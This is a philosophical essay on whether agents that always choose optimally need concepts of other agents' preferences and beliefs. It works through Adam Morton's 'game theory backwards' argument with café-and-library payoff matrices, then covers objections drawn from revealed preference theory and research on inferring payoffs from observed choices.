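# Do agents that always choose well need concepts of other agents' preferences and beliefs?

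## The question and the game theory it needs

Two friends, A and B, must each decide whether to spend the afternoon at a café or a library, and they cannot contact each other. B has a library book due today. At the café he would worry about the fine and enjoy nothing, even if A were there. At the library he would be content alone and happier with company. A likes both places equally and wants to be where B is. B can choose the library without considering what A will do, but A's own preferences do not settle where she should go until she has some idea of where B will be.

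The obvious way for her to get one is to think about what B wants. He has a book to return, so he will go to the library, so she should go there too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several agents do, starts from this kind of thinking. Its fundamental idea, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, is that each agent takes the others' deliberations into account. In *Psychology for Cooperators* (2001), the philosopher Adam Morton asked whether A would still need to think of B as someone who wants things, believes things and reasons about what to do if she had some other way of finding out which act is best for her in every situation she might meet. He answered that she would at least be able to, because she could work out what B prefers and believes from enough knowledge of best acts.

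Psychologists call the ability in question theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978) say an individual has it if he imputes mental states to himself and others. They called it a theory because nobody observes such states directly, and because one can use them to predict what others will do. They were writing about chimpanzees, and the states they considered included purpose, belief, doubt and pretending. Game theorists use a shorter list. *The economic approach to ‘theory of mind’* (2012) reduces the ability to a hierarchy: I know my own preferences, I have beliefs about yours, I have beliefs about your beliefs about mine, and so on. Morton's question mostly concerns preferences and beliefs in this minimal sense. Attributing a preference or belief to an agent means representing that agent as having it.

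### Reading a payoff matrix

The café and the library are only a story to go with the numbers in one of Morton's examples, which he calls Domcord I. The numbers are these:

| | B: café (b1) | B: library (b2) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: café (a1)** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A: library (a2)** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A picks the row and B picks the column, at the same time. Each cell is an outcome, and the two numbers in it are the payoffs, A's first and B's second. The payoffs represent each agent's preferences as a ranking of the outcomes, so A prefers one outcome to another if her payoff from it is higher. The ranking can reflect anything the agent cares about, including other people's welfare. Payoffs can't be compared between agents, so the two 2s in the bottom right cell do not mean that A and B are equally pleased.

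B's choice is the simpler one. If A goes to the café, B gets 0 at the café and 1 at the library. If A goes to the library, B gets 0 at the café and 2 at the library. The library is better for B either way, so going there (b2) is his dominant act. An act is dominant if it is better for its agent than every alternative, whatever the others do. In symbols, if u(a, b) is B's payoff when A does a and B does b, then u(a, b2) > u(a, b1) for every a. B can work this out from his own preferences alone, without any opinion about A.

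A does better at the café if B is there, 2 against 0, and better at the library if he is there, by the same margin. Her best act, the one that serves her preferences at least as well as any other given the situation and what the others do, therefore depends on B's choice. A situation is strategic for an agent when her best act depends on what others choose, so the afternoon is strategic for A but not for B.

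*Theory of Mind*, a modelling paper on how people infer each other's beliefs and preferences, uses influence to separate the two cases: if my actions cannot affect your surroundings, what I believe or feel is irrelevant to you. That is true, but influence alone does not make other minds relevant. A's choice affects B, who gets 2 with her company at the library and 1 without it, but he can ignore her because nothing she does changes which of his acts is best.

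### Forecasts, elimination and equilibrium

A will rarely be certain where B is going. Game theorists represent her confidence as a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be her degree of belief that B will be at the library. The expected payoff of an act is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by her degree of belief that she will get it. The café is therefore worth 2(1 − p) to her and the library 2p, so the library is the better choice if p is above one half. A best response is the act that does best given the others' choices or, as here, given a forecast of them.

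When an agent relies on forecasts, its best choice can depend on how much it prefers one outcome to another, as well as on how it ranks them. Suppose A values meeting at the café at 3 and meeting at the library at 2. She should then go to the library only if p is above 3/5. If she values meeting at the café at 10 instead, the threshold rises to 5/6, though her ranking of the outcomes has not changed. Numbers that represent strength of preference are called cardinal, and numbers that represent only the order are called ordinal.

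If q is B's degree of belief that A will be at the library, then b2 is worth (1 − q) + 2q, or 1 + q, to him and b1 is worth nothing, so no value of q makes the café his best response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the general theorem that no forecast makes an act a best response exactly when some other act, or some random mixture of acts, beats it whatever the others do. An agent can discard such an act without knowing anything about the others.

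A can now solve her problem in two steps. She strikes out b1, since B has no reason to choose it. In the remaining column the library is better for her than the café, so she strikes out a1 as well. This procedure, called iterated dominance, removes the dominated acts, then any acts that become dominated as a result, and so on until no dominated acts remain. A needs to know more to rule out a1 than B needs to know to rule out b1. She has to know B's options and payoffs, that B knows them too, and that B is rational, meaning that he chooses what is best for him given his own preferences. Longer games need more rounds, and each extra round may require a player to know one more thing about what the other knows.

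The two friends end up at the library, and neither would do better by going elsewhere alone. A combination of choices in which each is a best response to the others is a Nash equilibrium. Here (a2, b2) is the only one. If B had no book to return and wanted only to meet A, meeting at the café and meeting at the library would both be equilibria, and neither friend could work out from the payoffs where to go.

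Nash equilibrium is a condition only on players' choices, so people could satisfy it by habit or luck. In the simplest case, where each player picks a definite act, they are sure to satisfy it if each is rational and knows what the others will do. They need not know one another's payoffs or know that the others are rational.

In some games no pair of definite acts is an equilibrium. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever the result, the loser would rather have shown the other side. The equilibrium then consists of probabilities, which Brandenburger and Aumann (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, interpret as each player's conjecture about the other. Earlier writers had thought of players who deliberately randomise. The paper shows that two players' conjectures form an equilibrium if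 both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational, and know each other's conjectures, so the conditions include beliefs about beliefs. These conditions are sufficient, but players may reach an equilibrium without meeting them.

A might go to the library because she knows what B wants and that he acts on it, or simply because she knows he will be there. Robert Stalnaker, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that other agents' utilities matter to a decision only because, together with beliefs about their rationality, they help to predict what those agents will do. Kadane and Larkey go further and say that in a game played once, all of a player's opinions except the one about the opponent's behaviour are irrelevant and can be dropped from the analysis. If they are right, B's preferences are only one possible basis for predicting what he will do, and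 it is an open question whether an agent that always chooses well has to consider them.

### An agent that knows only what to do

Morton poses the question with an oracle. A asks it what to do and gets the answer "the library", without a reason. She can also ask about hypothetical situations, and again she learns only which act would be best. Morton allows that the oracle might be an ability to pick up cues in other people's behaviour that happen to correlate with the best choice, or some knowledge of the nervous system that has nothing to do with wanting or deciding. A's good choices must not come from thinking about B's preferences, so that one can ask whether such thinking was necessary without begging the question.

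The answer depends on what "need" means, and there are at least three claims that one might be making with it.

The most modest claim is that an agent that knows the best acts could work out facts about other agents' preferences and beliefs from what it knows, whether or not it ever does. Morton argues in this way from best acts to preferences, and concludes that optimal choosers are "in a position to ascribe beliefs and preferences to one another". It does not follow that they choose by ascribing them. A has her answer from the oracle before she derives anything, so what she then derives about B cannot be what led her to the library.

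One might claim instead that representations of other minds produce an agent's good choices. This is true of the artificial player described in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025), which its designers built to infer the hidden preferences, beliefs and strategies of others from their behaviour. The claim is harder to establish for animals and people, because good choices alone don't show how they were produced. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui et al., 2014) reports that chimpanzees in three competitive games chose each option about as often as equilibrium theory predicts, and came closer to the prediction than two samples of human players. The chimpanzees might have done this by thinking about what their opponents wanted, or by keeping track of what their opponents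 had done recently.

The most ambitious claim is that such representations are indispensable, meaning that no agent without them could choose as well. Morton begins his paper with a similar claim, that strategic thinking is impossible without concepts for the reasoning that leads from motives to acts. Morton (2000), in *The evolution of strategic thinking*, defines strategic thinking roughly as choosing in a way that takes account of the fact that the others are choosing too, in light of the same factors. An agent that does this already represents others as choosers, so the claim is nearly true by definition. An oracle is relevant to a different question, whether strategic situations require strategic thinking. A single agent that chose as well as any other without representing minds would refute indispensability, but no number of successful mind-readers would prove it.

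Different kinds of evidence bear on each of these claims. Proofs about what one can recover from an agent's choices bear on derivability, and experiments on how people and animals make decisions bear on use. Results about whether simple learners can do well while ignoring other agents' payoffs bear on indispensability. Evidence for one claim often does not support the others. For example, showing that an agent could attribute preferences to others does not show that it does, or that it must.

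People often call ideal agents "efficient", which can mislead in a similar way. The word can mean that an agent always chooses the best act, or that it chooses using little computation, memory or learning. An oracle makes A efficient in the first sense by stipulation, without counting the resources she uses. Suppose she got the same results by memorising an answer for every situation, recognising each by some outward mark. There are 6,561 ways to fill a two-by-two matrix with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, and 387,420,489 ways to fill a three-by-three matrix. Such an agent would choose as well as one that worked out its answers from everyone's preferences, but it would take a great deal of resources to build or train. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017) argue in *Applying “theory of mind”* that attributing preferences lets players learn faster in new situations. This is primarily a point about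 efficiency in the second sense, though the two senses are connected in practice because a slow learner makes worse choices until it has learned.

### Having the information and having the concept

Suppose a clerk keeps a register of everyone's parents. This information settles who is whose first cousin, yet the clerk may have no concept of a cousin. If someone spelled out the search, he could carry it out and get the names right, but he would not think of the relation as a single thing, or recognise it when two strangers mentioned a shared grandmother.

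A might stand in the same relation to B's preferences. Say she knows that B's best act is to go to the library whether she goes to the café or the library. This fixes how B ranks the outcomes within each row of the matrix. Morton describes what she has learned as facts about B's actual and possible choices that are "extensionally the same as B's preferences", meaning that they hold in the same cases. If a preference is just a pattern in what someone would choose, as some economists hold, A has learned what B prefers. If it is instead a state of mind that causes those choices, she has learned something that corresponds to his preferences, and she could know all of it without it ever occurring to her that B wanted anything.

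## Adam Morton's argument from best acts to preferences and beliefs

A can work out facts like these about B by asking only what her own best act is. Morton explains how in "Game theory backwards", the third section of his 2001 paper. He asks which everyday psychology would best suit ideally rational agents who gain by cooperating. He worries that it might be nothing like ours, because such agents might have better ways of thinking about one another that don't use the concepts of wanting or believing. He uses the argument to limit how different from ours their psychology could be.

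### The premises

Morton imagines agents who have adapted perfectly to their physical and social surroundings, and he makes five assumptions about them:

1. Each agent has a consistent set of preferences.
2. In every situation each agent has a best act, or several that are equally good, and chooses it.
3. Facts about the situation settle what the agents choose.
4. Agents can represent acts and outcomes. They can follow fairly complicated conditional reasoning, and they can consider what it would be best to do in situations they are not in.
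5. Each agent has an oracle, which can be anything that gives the best act.

The fifth premise sets this argument apart from Morton's earlier work. He had been applying game theory to how people understand each other since at least *Game Theory and Knowledge of Simulation* (1994). *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device* (1996) argued that people can coordinate without first predicting one another's acts. A frightened four-year-old who runs towards a parent expects the parent to respond to her fear in some way, but does not predict whether the parent will stand still, come to meet her or head for safety. She forms this expectation while deciding to run. But the procedure Morton offered as a model of such decisions begins with the beliefs and desires of everyone involved. The agent uses them to find the outcomes that count as standard solutions and keeps those of her own acts that could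 lead to one. She then rules out any act for which she cannot expect the others to do their part, and picks from what is left.

Oracles first appear in Morton's 2000 paper on the evolution of strategic thinking. An oracle there takes a description of the situation, including the other agents' preferences, and returns an act. For example, EQU returns an act that belongs to an equilibrium, and MINIMAX returns the act whose worst result is least bad. Morton lets two agents choose which oracle to follow before they play. Suppose both follow EQU in a game with one equilibrium. If one of them switches to another oracle, only her own act can change, and by the definition of an equilibrium no other act does better against her opponent's act. He infers that evolution would favour some approximation to EQU. Later in the paper he claims there is a "unique cognitive strategy" for finding equilibria,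 which is to ascribe preferences to individuals and work out how they might reason. But an argument whose oracles already take preferences as input can't show that agents need to ascribe them. In 2001 he drops that input, and preferences enter the argument only as something an agent can infer from an oracle's answers.

To infer anything about B, A has to know some of the premises as well as satisfy them. In particular, she must be able to count on B to choose his best act, because otherwise she could infer nothing about him from her own best act. In iterated dominance she infers her best act from this assumption and B's payoffs, whereas in the reverse argument she infers some of B's payoffs from the same assumption and her best act.

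Morton uses an oracle rather than a seemingly simpler device that forecasts B's act because he thinks nobody can begin a strategic decision with probabilities for the others' choices. Working out what they will do is most of the problem, and once A has done it she faces an ordinary choice under uncertainty. He also appeals to a symmetry between the players. If A could start with a probability that B will go to the library, B could start with one for A's choice, and A could then look up her own probable choice instead of deciding. This second reason is weaker, because A might have a good forecast of B without knowing B's forecast of her, or might know it and not accept it.

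### Domcord I in reverse

Morton named the game Domcord, for dominance and coordination, because player B has a dominant act, b2, and player A has to coordinate with it. The usual way to work out A's best act, a2, is to start from B's dominant act.

Now suppose A has only the oracle's answer, a2. She begins by asking about a variant in which b1 is unavailable to B. Perhaps the café has banned him, though she can still go to either place. The answer is a2. She then asks about a variant in which b2 is unavailable, and this time the answer is a1. (In the online text of the paper b1 is "available" in the first variant, a slip that would defeat the purpose of the question.)

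A can already learn some facts about herself from these answers. Her best act differs between the two variants, so neither of her acts is best whatever B does. We would say that she has no dominant act. The first answer also corresponds to a preference for (a2, b2) over (a1, b2), and the second to a preference for (a1, b1) over (a2, b1).

She can then infer B's preferences. In the actual situation she has a single best act, even though neither of her acts is best against both of his. Something must therefore rule out one of B's acts, and since he has only two, Morton concludes that the other must be dominant. If b1 were dominant, B would go to the café and A's best act would be a1. But her best act is a2, so B's dominant act must be b2. He therefore prefers (a1, b2) to (a1, b1) and (a2, b2) to (a2, b1). The matrix confirms this, since he gets 1 rather than 0 in the top row and 2 rather than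 0 in the bottom row.

The least secure step is the inference that B has a dominant act. If B had no dominant act, his best act would depend on A's, and there would be either two equilibria in definite acts or none. Morton assumes that A would then have no single best act. When there are two equilibria, this is a substantial assumption about what an oracle could answer.

A can find the same two preferences by a shorter route if she may also ask what is best for B, as Morton sometimes allows. She asks what B should do if she could go only to the café, and what he should do if she could go only to the library. The answer is b2 both times. The longer route is more surprising because it uses only A's own best acts, in the actual situation and the two variants, to determine part of what B wants.

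### Preference defined by best acts

A moves from best acts to preferences by using a definition. According to Morton, an agent prefers outcome x to outcome y if, given a choice between an act that produces x but not y and an act that produces y but not x, the first act is best for her. He calls this definition very constrained, since it covers only cases where the agent has such a choice, and most often she does not.

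The restriction matters even in Domcord I. B chooses the column, so his choice never decides between two outcomes in the same column. A cannot discover from the game and her two variants that he is happier at the library with her than without her, because he would go there either way. She also cannot discover whether he would mind being alone at the café.

The strength of the agents' preferences is also mostly out of reach. Morton points out that a scale with only two values, which he calls "want/don't want", is enough for Domcord I. With 1 for want and 0 for don't want, the game looks like this:

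| | B: café (b1) | B: library (b2) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: café (a1)** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A: library (a2)** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

On the two-value scale, A wants to be with B and B wants to be at the library. The numbers no longer include B's pleasure in A's company, but both players' best acts are the same as before. Morton thinks this scale is enough in surprisingly many situations. Agents who know only this much about each other would then know all they need to choose well, and an agent who reasons back from best acts in those situations can't recover finer preferences. As she compares more pairs of outcomes, she can distinguish more levels of preference.

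More elaborate variants allow more comparisons. Morton describes one in which b1 is available only together with a1, and b2 only together with a2. B is in effect deciding whether both friends go to the café or both go to the library. His best act is the library, so he prefers (a2, b2) to (a1, b1), two outcomes that differ in both players' acts. (Morton's text gives the result as a preference for (a1, b2) over (a2, b1). B has that preference too, but to reveal it he would need the opposite variant, in which A has to go wherever he does not.)

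One can take the method further than Morton does here. In a variant where B will be at the library anyway and decides only whether A joins him, his best act would show that he likes her company. If A may suppose any variant, the definition can cover every pair of outcomes, but she then depends more on her ability to reason about situations quite unlike the actual one.

### Domcord II and what A believes

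In Domcord I only A has to think about the other player. Morton adds a third act for B to produce a game in which both do. To extend the story, let the library have a silent reading room (b2) and a room where people may talk (b3). A now likes the café better than the library as long as B is there, and if both are at the library she will find him in either room. B still has his book to return. If A stays away he would rather read in silence, and if she comes he would rather talk. This gives the following payoffs:

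| | B: café (b1) | B: reading room (b2) | B: talking room (b3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: café (a1)** | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A: library (a2)** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

The café is worse for B than either room whatever A does, but which room is better depends on where A goes. She wants to be where he is and can see that he will not go to the café, so she will go to the library. B should therefore go to the room where they can talk. To reach this answer in the usual way, he has to think about how A reasons about him.

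Now suppose B has only the oracle's answer, that his best act is b3. He asks about variants in which A has a single act, and learns that his best act would be b2 if she could go only to the café and b3 if she could go only to the library. By removing his own acts one at a time, he also learns that b1 is worse than both b2 and b3 in each case. If A's best act were going to the café, his would be b2, so her best act must be going to the library.

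Morton says that B can also know that a2 is not dominant for A. To learn this, B needs an oracle that gives the best acts of both players. Removing acts and asking only about his own best act is not enough, because if he could go only to the café, his best act would be to go there whatever A preferred. With an oracle for both players, he can learn that A should go to the café if B could go only there, and to the library if B could go only to one of its rooms. Her reason for choosing the library must therefore have something to do with where he will be.

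Morton then draws a conclusion that does not follow. He has B infer that A prefers (a1, b1) to (a1, b2) and (a2, b2) to (a2, b1). He calls these preferences horizontal because they compare outcomes in the same row, which differ only in what B does. The matrix does give A these preferences. But suppose she got an extra 10 whenever B was at the library, perhaps because he had promised to borrow a book for her. Her payoffs in the second and third columns would rise to 10 in the top row and 12 in the bottom row. If she were at the café, she would now prefer B to be at the library rather than with her, since 10 is more than 3, but her best act against each of his acts would not change. So B can infer only how A ranks outcomes within a column, for example that she prefers (a1, b1) to (a2, b1). Morton makes the corresponding point about B in Domcord I. To learn A's horizontal preferences, B would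 need a variant in which her choice determines where he goes.

The inference to A's beliefs does not depend on this mistake. She would do better at the café if B were going there, so if she chooses the library she must believe that he will choose b2 or b3, and that neither outcome in the first column will occur. Morton suggests that this gives "the practical content for B of A's belief about these outcomes". B has to assume that she based her choice on what she expected him to do, although by Morton's own premises she might have been following an oracle.

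A's choice of the library also shows less about her confidence than Morton implies. If r is her degree of belief that B will be at the café, the café is worth 3r to her and the library 2(1 − r), so she should choose the library whenever r is below 2/5. She could therefore choose it with a fair amount of doubt that B will be there, and B could calculate the threshold only if he knew her cardinal payoffs. Morton treats the belief as all or nothing, which is reasonable if A can count on B to choose his best act and knows that it is not the café.

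Domcord II requires a finer scale than want and don't want. When A is at the café, B's best acts in the variants give the order reading room, talking room, café, which makes three levels. Morton says it is not hard to construct a Domcord III with another layer of reasoning, and so on without limit. One way is to add an act a3, in which A brings a board game to the library, with payoffs of 0, 0 if B is at the café, 1, 1 if he is in the reading room and 3, 2 if he is in the talking room. A's best act is now a3, because B will be in the talking room. He will go there because he expects her at the library, and he expects her there because he knows she does not expect him at the café. A could work back from her best act and enough variants to a belief of B's about one of her own beliefs.

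### What the argument establishes

Morton concludes that an agent's best acts in a "sufficiently rich variety of strategic situations" determine her preferences and beliefs and those of the agents she interacts with. If she had an oracle for all possible strategic situations involving herself and one other agent, she could deduce every fact about the other's preferences that is relevant to the best acts in those situations. Agents who choose optimally can therefore ascribe to one another the preferences and beliefs that bear on their best acts.

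Morton generalizes from two worked games and the description of a third, without proving the result for every kind of game. His conclusion also covers only preferences and beliefs about the agents' acts and what results from combinations of them, which are a small part of what people ordinarily think about each other. A could know all of these preferences and beliefs of B's without knowing whether he was shy. Morton calls this the very bottom level of a psychology, and expects any workable one to be much richer.

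Morton also tentatively suggests that an agent can attribute preferences to herself only if she conceives of others as having them too. The examples do show that A works out her own preferences and B's by the same method, asking what situations and best acts imply about each player. But in Domcord I she learns her own preferences from variants in which B has only one act available, and at that stage she doesn't need to think of him as preferring anything.

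The other claim concerns finely graded preferences. Morton suspects that the idea of wanting one thing slightly more than another may depend on the idea of one person thinking about another's thoughts about the first, although the idea of slight preference seems simpler. His reason is that an agent who works back from best acts gets finer distinctions from games with more layers of reasoning. This is true of his examples as he builds them, but it is less clear that the layers are necessary. Variants that give B control over A's act also yield new comparisons, and in those variants B does not have to reason about A at all.

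A year later, in *The Importance of Being Understood*, Morton (2002) described a more everyday way of going from choices to minds. In what he calls solution thinking, a person first finds the solution to a cooperative problem and then reasons back from it to what the other person will do. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews recounts his example, in which you and a helper carry a table through a narrow doorway. It matters little whether you turn it left or right as long as you both turn it the same way. Your helper moves as if to go right, you shift your hands to match, and you then expect him to go right partly because that is now what he should do. You need not have started with his interests. Morton accepts that you read your helper's intention from the way he moved, but replies that his movement also depends on yours, since he would probably not have gone right if you had moved as if to go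 left. Unlike the agents in the reverse argument, people who solve problems this way have no oracle and begin with a solution for both parties, but they too can settle what to do before they think about what the other person wants.

### The challenge to eliminative materialism

Eliminative materialists hold that there are no beliefs or desires. On their view, everyday psychology is a false theory that a scientific account of the brain should eventually replace. Morton says they should note his conclusion, because it implies that anyone who can choose well in strategic situations can also ascribe beliefs, desires and thinking, and so has the core of everyday psychology.

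Because the fifth premise is permissive, the oracle can be a piece of brain science. Suppose people gave up all talk of wanting and believing and relied on a neuroscience good enough to tell them their best acts. If they could also think about variants, they could use its answers to work out what we call their preferences and some of what we call their beliefs. They might never bother to do so, but any science that guided them well in strategic situations would also enable them to draw the old distinctions.

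Even if the agents drew these distinctions, the distinctions might not be true of anything inside people's heads. An eliminativist could grant that B's best acts form the pattern we associate with wanting to go to the library, and still deny that any state of wanting produces them. Morton also assumes in his first premise that the agents have preferences, so an eliminativist would want to restate that premise first.

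Morton gave eliminativism only a parenthesis in 2001 and did not develop the subject much afterwards. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2002 book contains a one-line attack on eliminativism and little else about it. Richter, in a review that shares the book's title, *The Importance of Being Understood*, notes that Morton's method excludes eliminativists from the start because they reject everyday mental terms, although Morton does argue with them briefly. Morton's 2009 handbook chapter, *Folk Psychology*, lists questions whose answers one can easily imagine going either way, including whether everyday psychology is true and whether an experimental theory might replace it.

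## Objections to the argument, and what each one costs it

An eliminativist doubts that B has any preferences. A more modest objection is that B has preferences, but A's method leads her to attribute the wrong ones to him. Her riskiest step is in Domcord I, where she has a single best act but no dominant act, and infers from this that B must have a dominant act.

### Two places to meet

Suppose B has returned his book. Both friends now want only to be together, and both would rather meet at the café than at the library. Morton does not discuss this game, but his premises don't exclude it.

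| | B: café (b1) | B: library (b2) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: café (a1)** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A: library (a2)** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A asks the oracle what to do, and it tells her to go to the café. It would give the same answer if B could go only to the café, but if he could go only to the library, it would send her to the library. So A has a single best act but no dominant one, and by Morton's reasoning B must have a dominant act. That act has to be going to the café, because if it were going to the library, A should go to the library too. She concludes that if she were at the library, B would rather be alone at the café than join her. This is false, because he would get 0 at the café and 1 at the library.

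More careful reasoning about the same three answers would not help her, because she would also get them if B really did prefer the café wherever she was. The two possible Bs differ only in the last line of this table:

| Question | B wants only to meet A | B prefers the café whatever A does |
|---|---|---|
| A's best act in the actual situation | café | café |
| A's best act if B can go only to the café | café | café |
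| A's best act if B can go only to the library | library | library |
| B's best act if A can go only to the café | café | café |
| B's best act if A can go only to the library | library | café |

Morton could reply that the oracle should not have given a single answer. He allows a situation to have several equally good acts, and if the café and the library were equally good for A, her inference would never begin. But they are rarely equally good. If p is again her degree of belief that B will be at the library, the café is worth 2(1 − p) to her and the library is worth p, and these are equal only if p is 2/3. If B is in fact going to the café, the café is better.

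The step is therefore invalid, though half of what A inferred from it still follows. Going to the café is best for her only if B is going there, and he chooses what is best for him given what she does. So he prefers (a1, b1) to (a1, b2). In Domcord I, she can similarly infer that B would rather join her at the library than go to the café without her, but not that he would still choose the library if she went to the café.

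### Asking about B, or betting on him

A can get the missing half by the shorter route of supposing that she has only one act available and asking what is best for B. She then doesn't need the inference about dominance.

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which an observer tries to work out players' preferences from what they choose as their available acts vary. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, gave conditions under which such choices could be Nash equilibria for some set of preferences. His method needs cases in which only one player has a choice of acts, as Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games*. Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, shows that if the observer has these one-player cases for every combination of acts in the games played,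 a simple consistency check, which a computer can do quickly, settles whether any preferences fit.

Galambos also gives an example of what can go wrong without them. One player chooses U or D, the other chooses from L, M and R, and the observer sees every equilibrium of each game they play:

- When the second player can choose L or M, the result is (D, L).
- When the second player can choose M or R, the result is (U, R).
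- When the first player has only U, the second prefers M to L.
- When the first player has only D, the second prefers M to R.

These choices pass the consistency check, yet no preferences fit them all. If the first player prefers U to D when the other chooses M, then (U, M) should have been an equilibrium of the first game. If she prefers D, then (D, M) should have been an equilibrium of the second. There is no record of what she would do if M were the other player's only option. Galambos proves that without such cases the general problem is NP-complete, even with two players, which means no one knows a method that solves it quickly in every case. A knows from Morton's first premise that some preferences fit, but finding them could still be very hard.

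Interpreting even complete data requires assuming that each agent chooses for himself. Sprumont proves that if two agents' definite choices could be Nash equilibria for some preferences, they could also be Pareto optima for some preferences, perhaps different ones. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would be better for one agent without being worse for another. B might therefore go to the library because the friends choose as a pair, and A can rule this out only because one of her premises is that B chooses his own best act.

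If the oracle answered questions only about A, she could still find out about B by asking about bets, which Morton does not mention. In the game with two places to meet, she can ask about a variant in which she can go only to the library but may bet a friend a coffee on where B will be. Her acts are now the two possible bets. Neither is dominant, because the right bet depends on where B goes, and the oracle's answer is to bet on the library. This time she can safely infer that B has a dominant act, because he gets the same payoffs however she bets. So his best act when she is at the library is to go there too, and she no longer thinks he would rather be alone at the café.

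Side bets remove the difference between the two oracles, as long as B knows where A is and does not care who wins the coffee at stake. If B would walk across town to make A lose, the bet has changed his preferences and the oracle's answer is useless. The bets also make the oracle predict B's acts, and Morton wanted to avoid using a device that does that.

### Games without a single best act

In another game that Morton does not consider, the friends have quarrelled. A still wants to find B, but B wants to avoid her. He likes having the café to himself three times as much as having the library to himself.

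| | B: café (b1) | B: library (b2) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: café (a1)** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **A: library (a2)** | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |

As in matching pennies, no pair of definite acts is an equilibrium, so the two agents cannot satisfy Morton's second premise unless random mixtures count as acts.

In the equilibrium, A goes to the café with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/2. A's probability depends only on B's payoffs. If she goes to the café with probability x, B's expected payoff is x from the library and 3(1 − x) from the café, and these are equal when x is 3/4. More generally, if B gets g from having the library to himself and h from having the café to himself, x is h/(g + h). Someone who knew that 3/4 was the right probability for A could therefore work out that B values the café three times as highly as the library, whereas A's best acts in Domcord I do not reveal how strong B's preferences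 are.

An oracle that gives best acts has no basis for singling out 3/4. If B goes to each place half the time, A finds him half the time however she chooses. Every act is equally good, so she learns nothing about B from an answer that permits them all. If she asked instead for the safest mixture, the answer would be half and half, which depends only on her own payoffs and guarantees her an average of 1/2 whatever B does. The equilibrium mixture guarantees her only 1/4. An oracle like EQU in Morton's 2000 paper could return 3/4, but only if it is given the players' preferences. If an equilibrium mixture is a conjecture, as Brandenburger and Aumann interpret it, the 3/4 describes what B expects of A and is not advice to her.

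Economists also have to guard against ties. Barman and colleagues count only strict equilibria, in which a player who switched alone would do worse, because otherwise payoffs of zero everywhere would explain any choices. *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (2013) also excludes such trivial games when it infers payoffs from mixed strategies, but it starts from a record of the mixed strategies players have used, which A does not have.

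A can do better by asking about variants in which B knows where she will be. If she could go only to the café, his best act would be to go to the library, and vice versa. She can also suppose that a lottery with known odds decides where she goes. B's best act would be the café if her chance of going there was below 3/4, and the library if it was above. This gives her the three-to-one ratio without an equilibrium, and B has a single best act in every situation she uses except the one where he is indifferent. Morton must therefore concede that in games like this A learns nothing about B from the actual situation and has to learn everything from supposed ones.

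### What B wants and what he expects

If A sees B go to the library, B may be going there regardless of what she does, or because he expects to find her there. She can separate these explanations by asking what he should do if he knew she could go only to the café. He would still go to the library if he had a book to return, but he would go to the café if he wanted company. This fixes what he believes about her, so any remaining difference must be in what he wants.

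Philosophers of economics have argued about this problem for decades in connection with revealed preference theory, which identifies preferences with patterns of choice. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference and that they cannot avoid referring to subjective states, which is especially clear when they try to apply the notion to games. In a game, a player's choice depends on what she expects the others to do, so her choice alone does not show how she ranks the outcomes.

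The economist Ken Binmore proposed a way round this that closely resembles A's variants. To fill in a player's payoffs, he asks what she would do if she already knew what her opponent had chosen. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, objects that players in the actual game do not know this, so Binmore has changed the game. Lehtinen uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to show why this matters. Each player has a dominant act, but both prefer the result when neither chooses it to the result when both do. If we may consider choices that the players do not face, we could also let them choose directly between these two results. They would choose the better one, but we could not infer from this how they will play the actual game.

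Lehtinen objects to using such choices to define payoffs or to predict how the original game will be played. A uses her variants only to find out what B prefers, so it doesn't matter that they are different situations, as long as B ranks the outcomes the same way in all of them. Sometimes he won't, for example if he enjoys A's company at the library only when she could have gone elsewhere. If she asks what he would do with the library as her only option, she will get the right answer for that situation but wrongly conclude that he never wants her there.

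In *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, Berneman objects more generally that someone's choices would not reveal his preferences even if we knew his beliefs, because beliefs and preferences together are not enough to produce a choice. This is a serious problem for anyone studying real people. Morton avoids it by assuming that his agents always choose what is best for them, so his conclusion applies to people only to the extent that they do the same.

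### The wrong box

Changing the available acts does not always separate belief from preference. Suppose B leaves his book in the left of two boxes, and while he is out someone moves it to the right one. He comes back and opens the left box. He may want the book and believe it is still there, or he may want an empty box for his coat and know that only the left one is empty. Say he gets 1 if he finds what he wants and 0 otherwise. On either explanation, he expects 1 from opening the left box and 0 from opening the right box or walking away. Whichever of these acts A removes, B's best remaining acts are the same on both explanations.

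A can tell whether B wants the book or an empty box by asking what he would do if he had watched someone move the book. He would open the right-hand box if he wanted the book, and would still open the left-hand one if he wanted an empty box. A does not need the concept of belief to ask this, because the imagined case differs only in where B was when someone moved the book. She does have to assume that watching the move would not change what he wants.

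*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues that objections based on belief show only that the theory must include some mental states in its description of the options. If B is described as choosing "the box he thinks has the book in it", for instance, his choice reveals that he wants the book. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman, 2023) replies to Thoma, among others, and still considers the theory untenable. Thoma's defence may be enough for economists, but it would not help A, who would need to know what B believes to describe his options.

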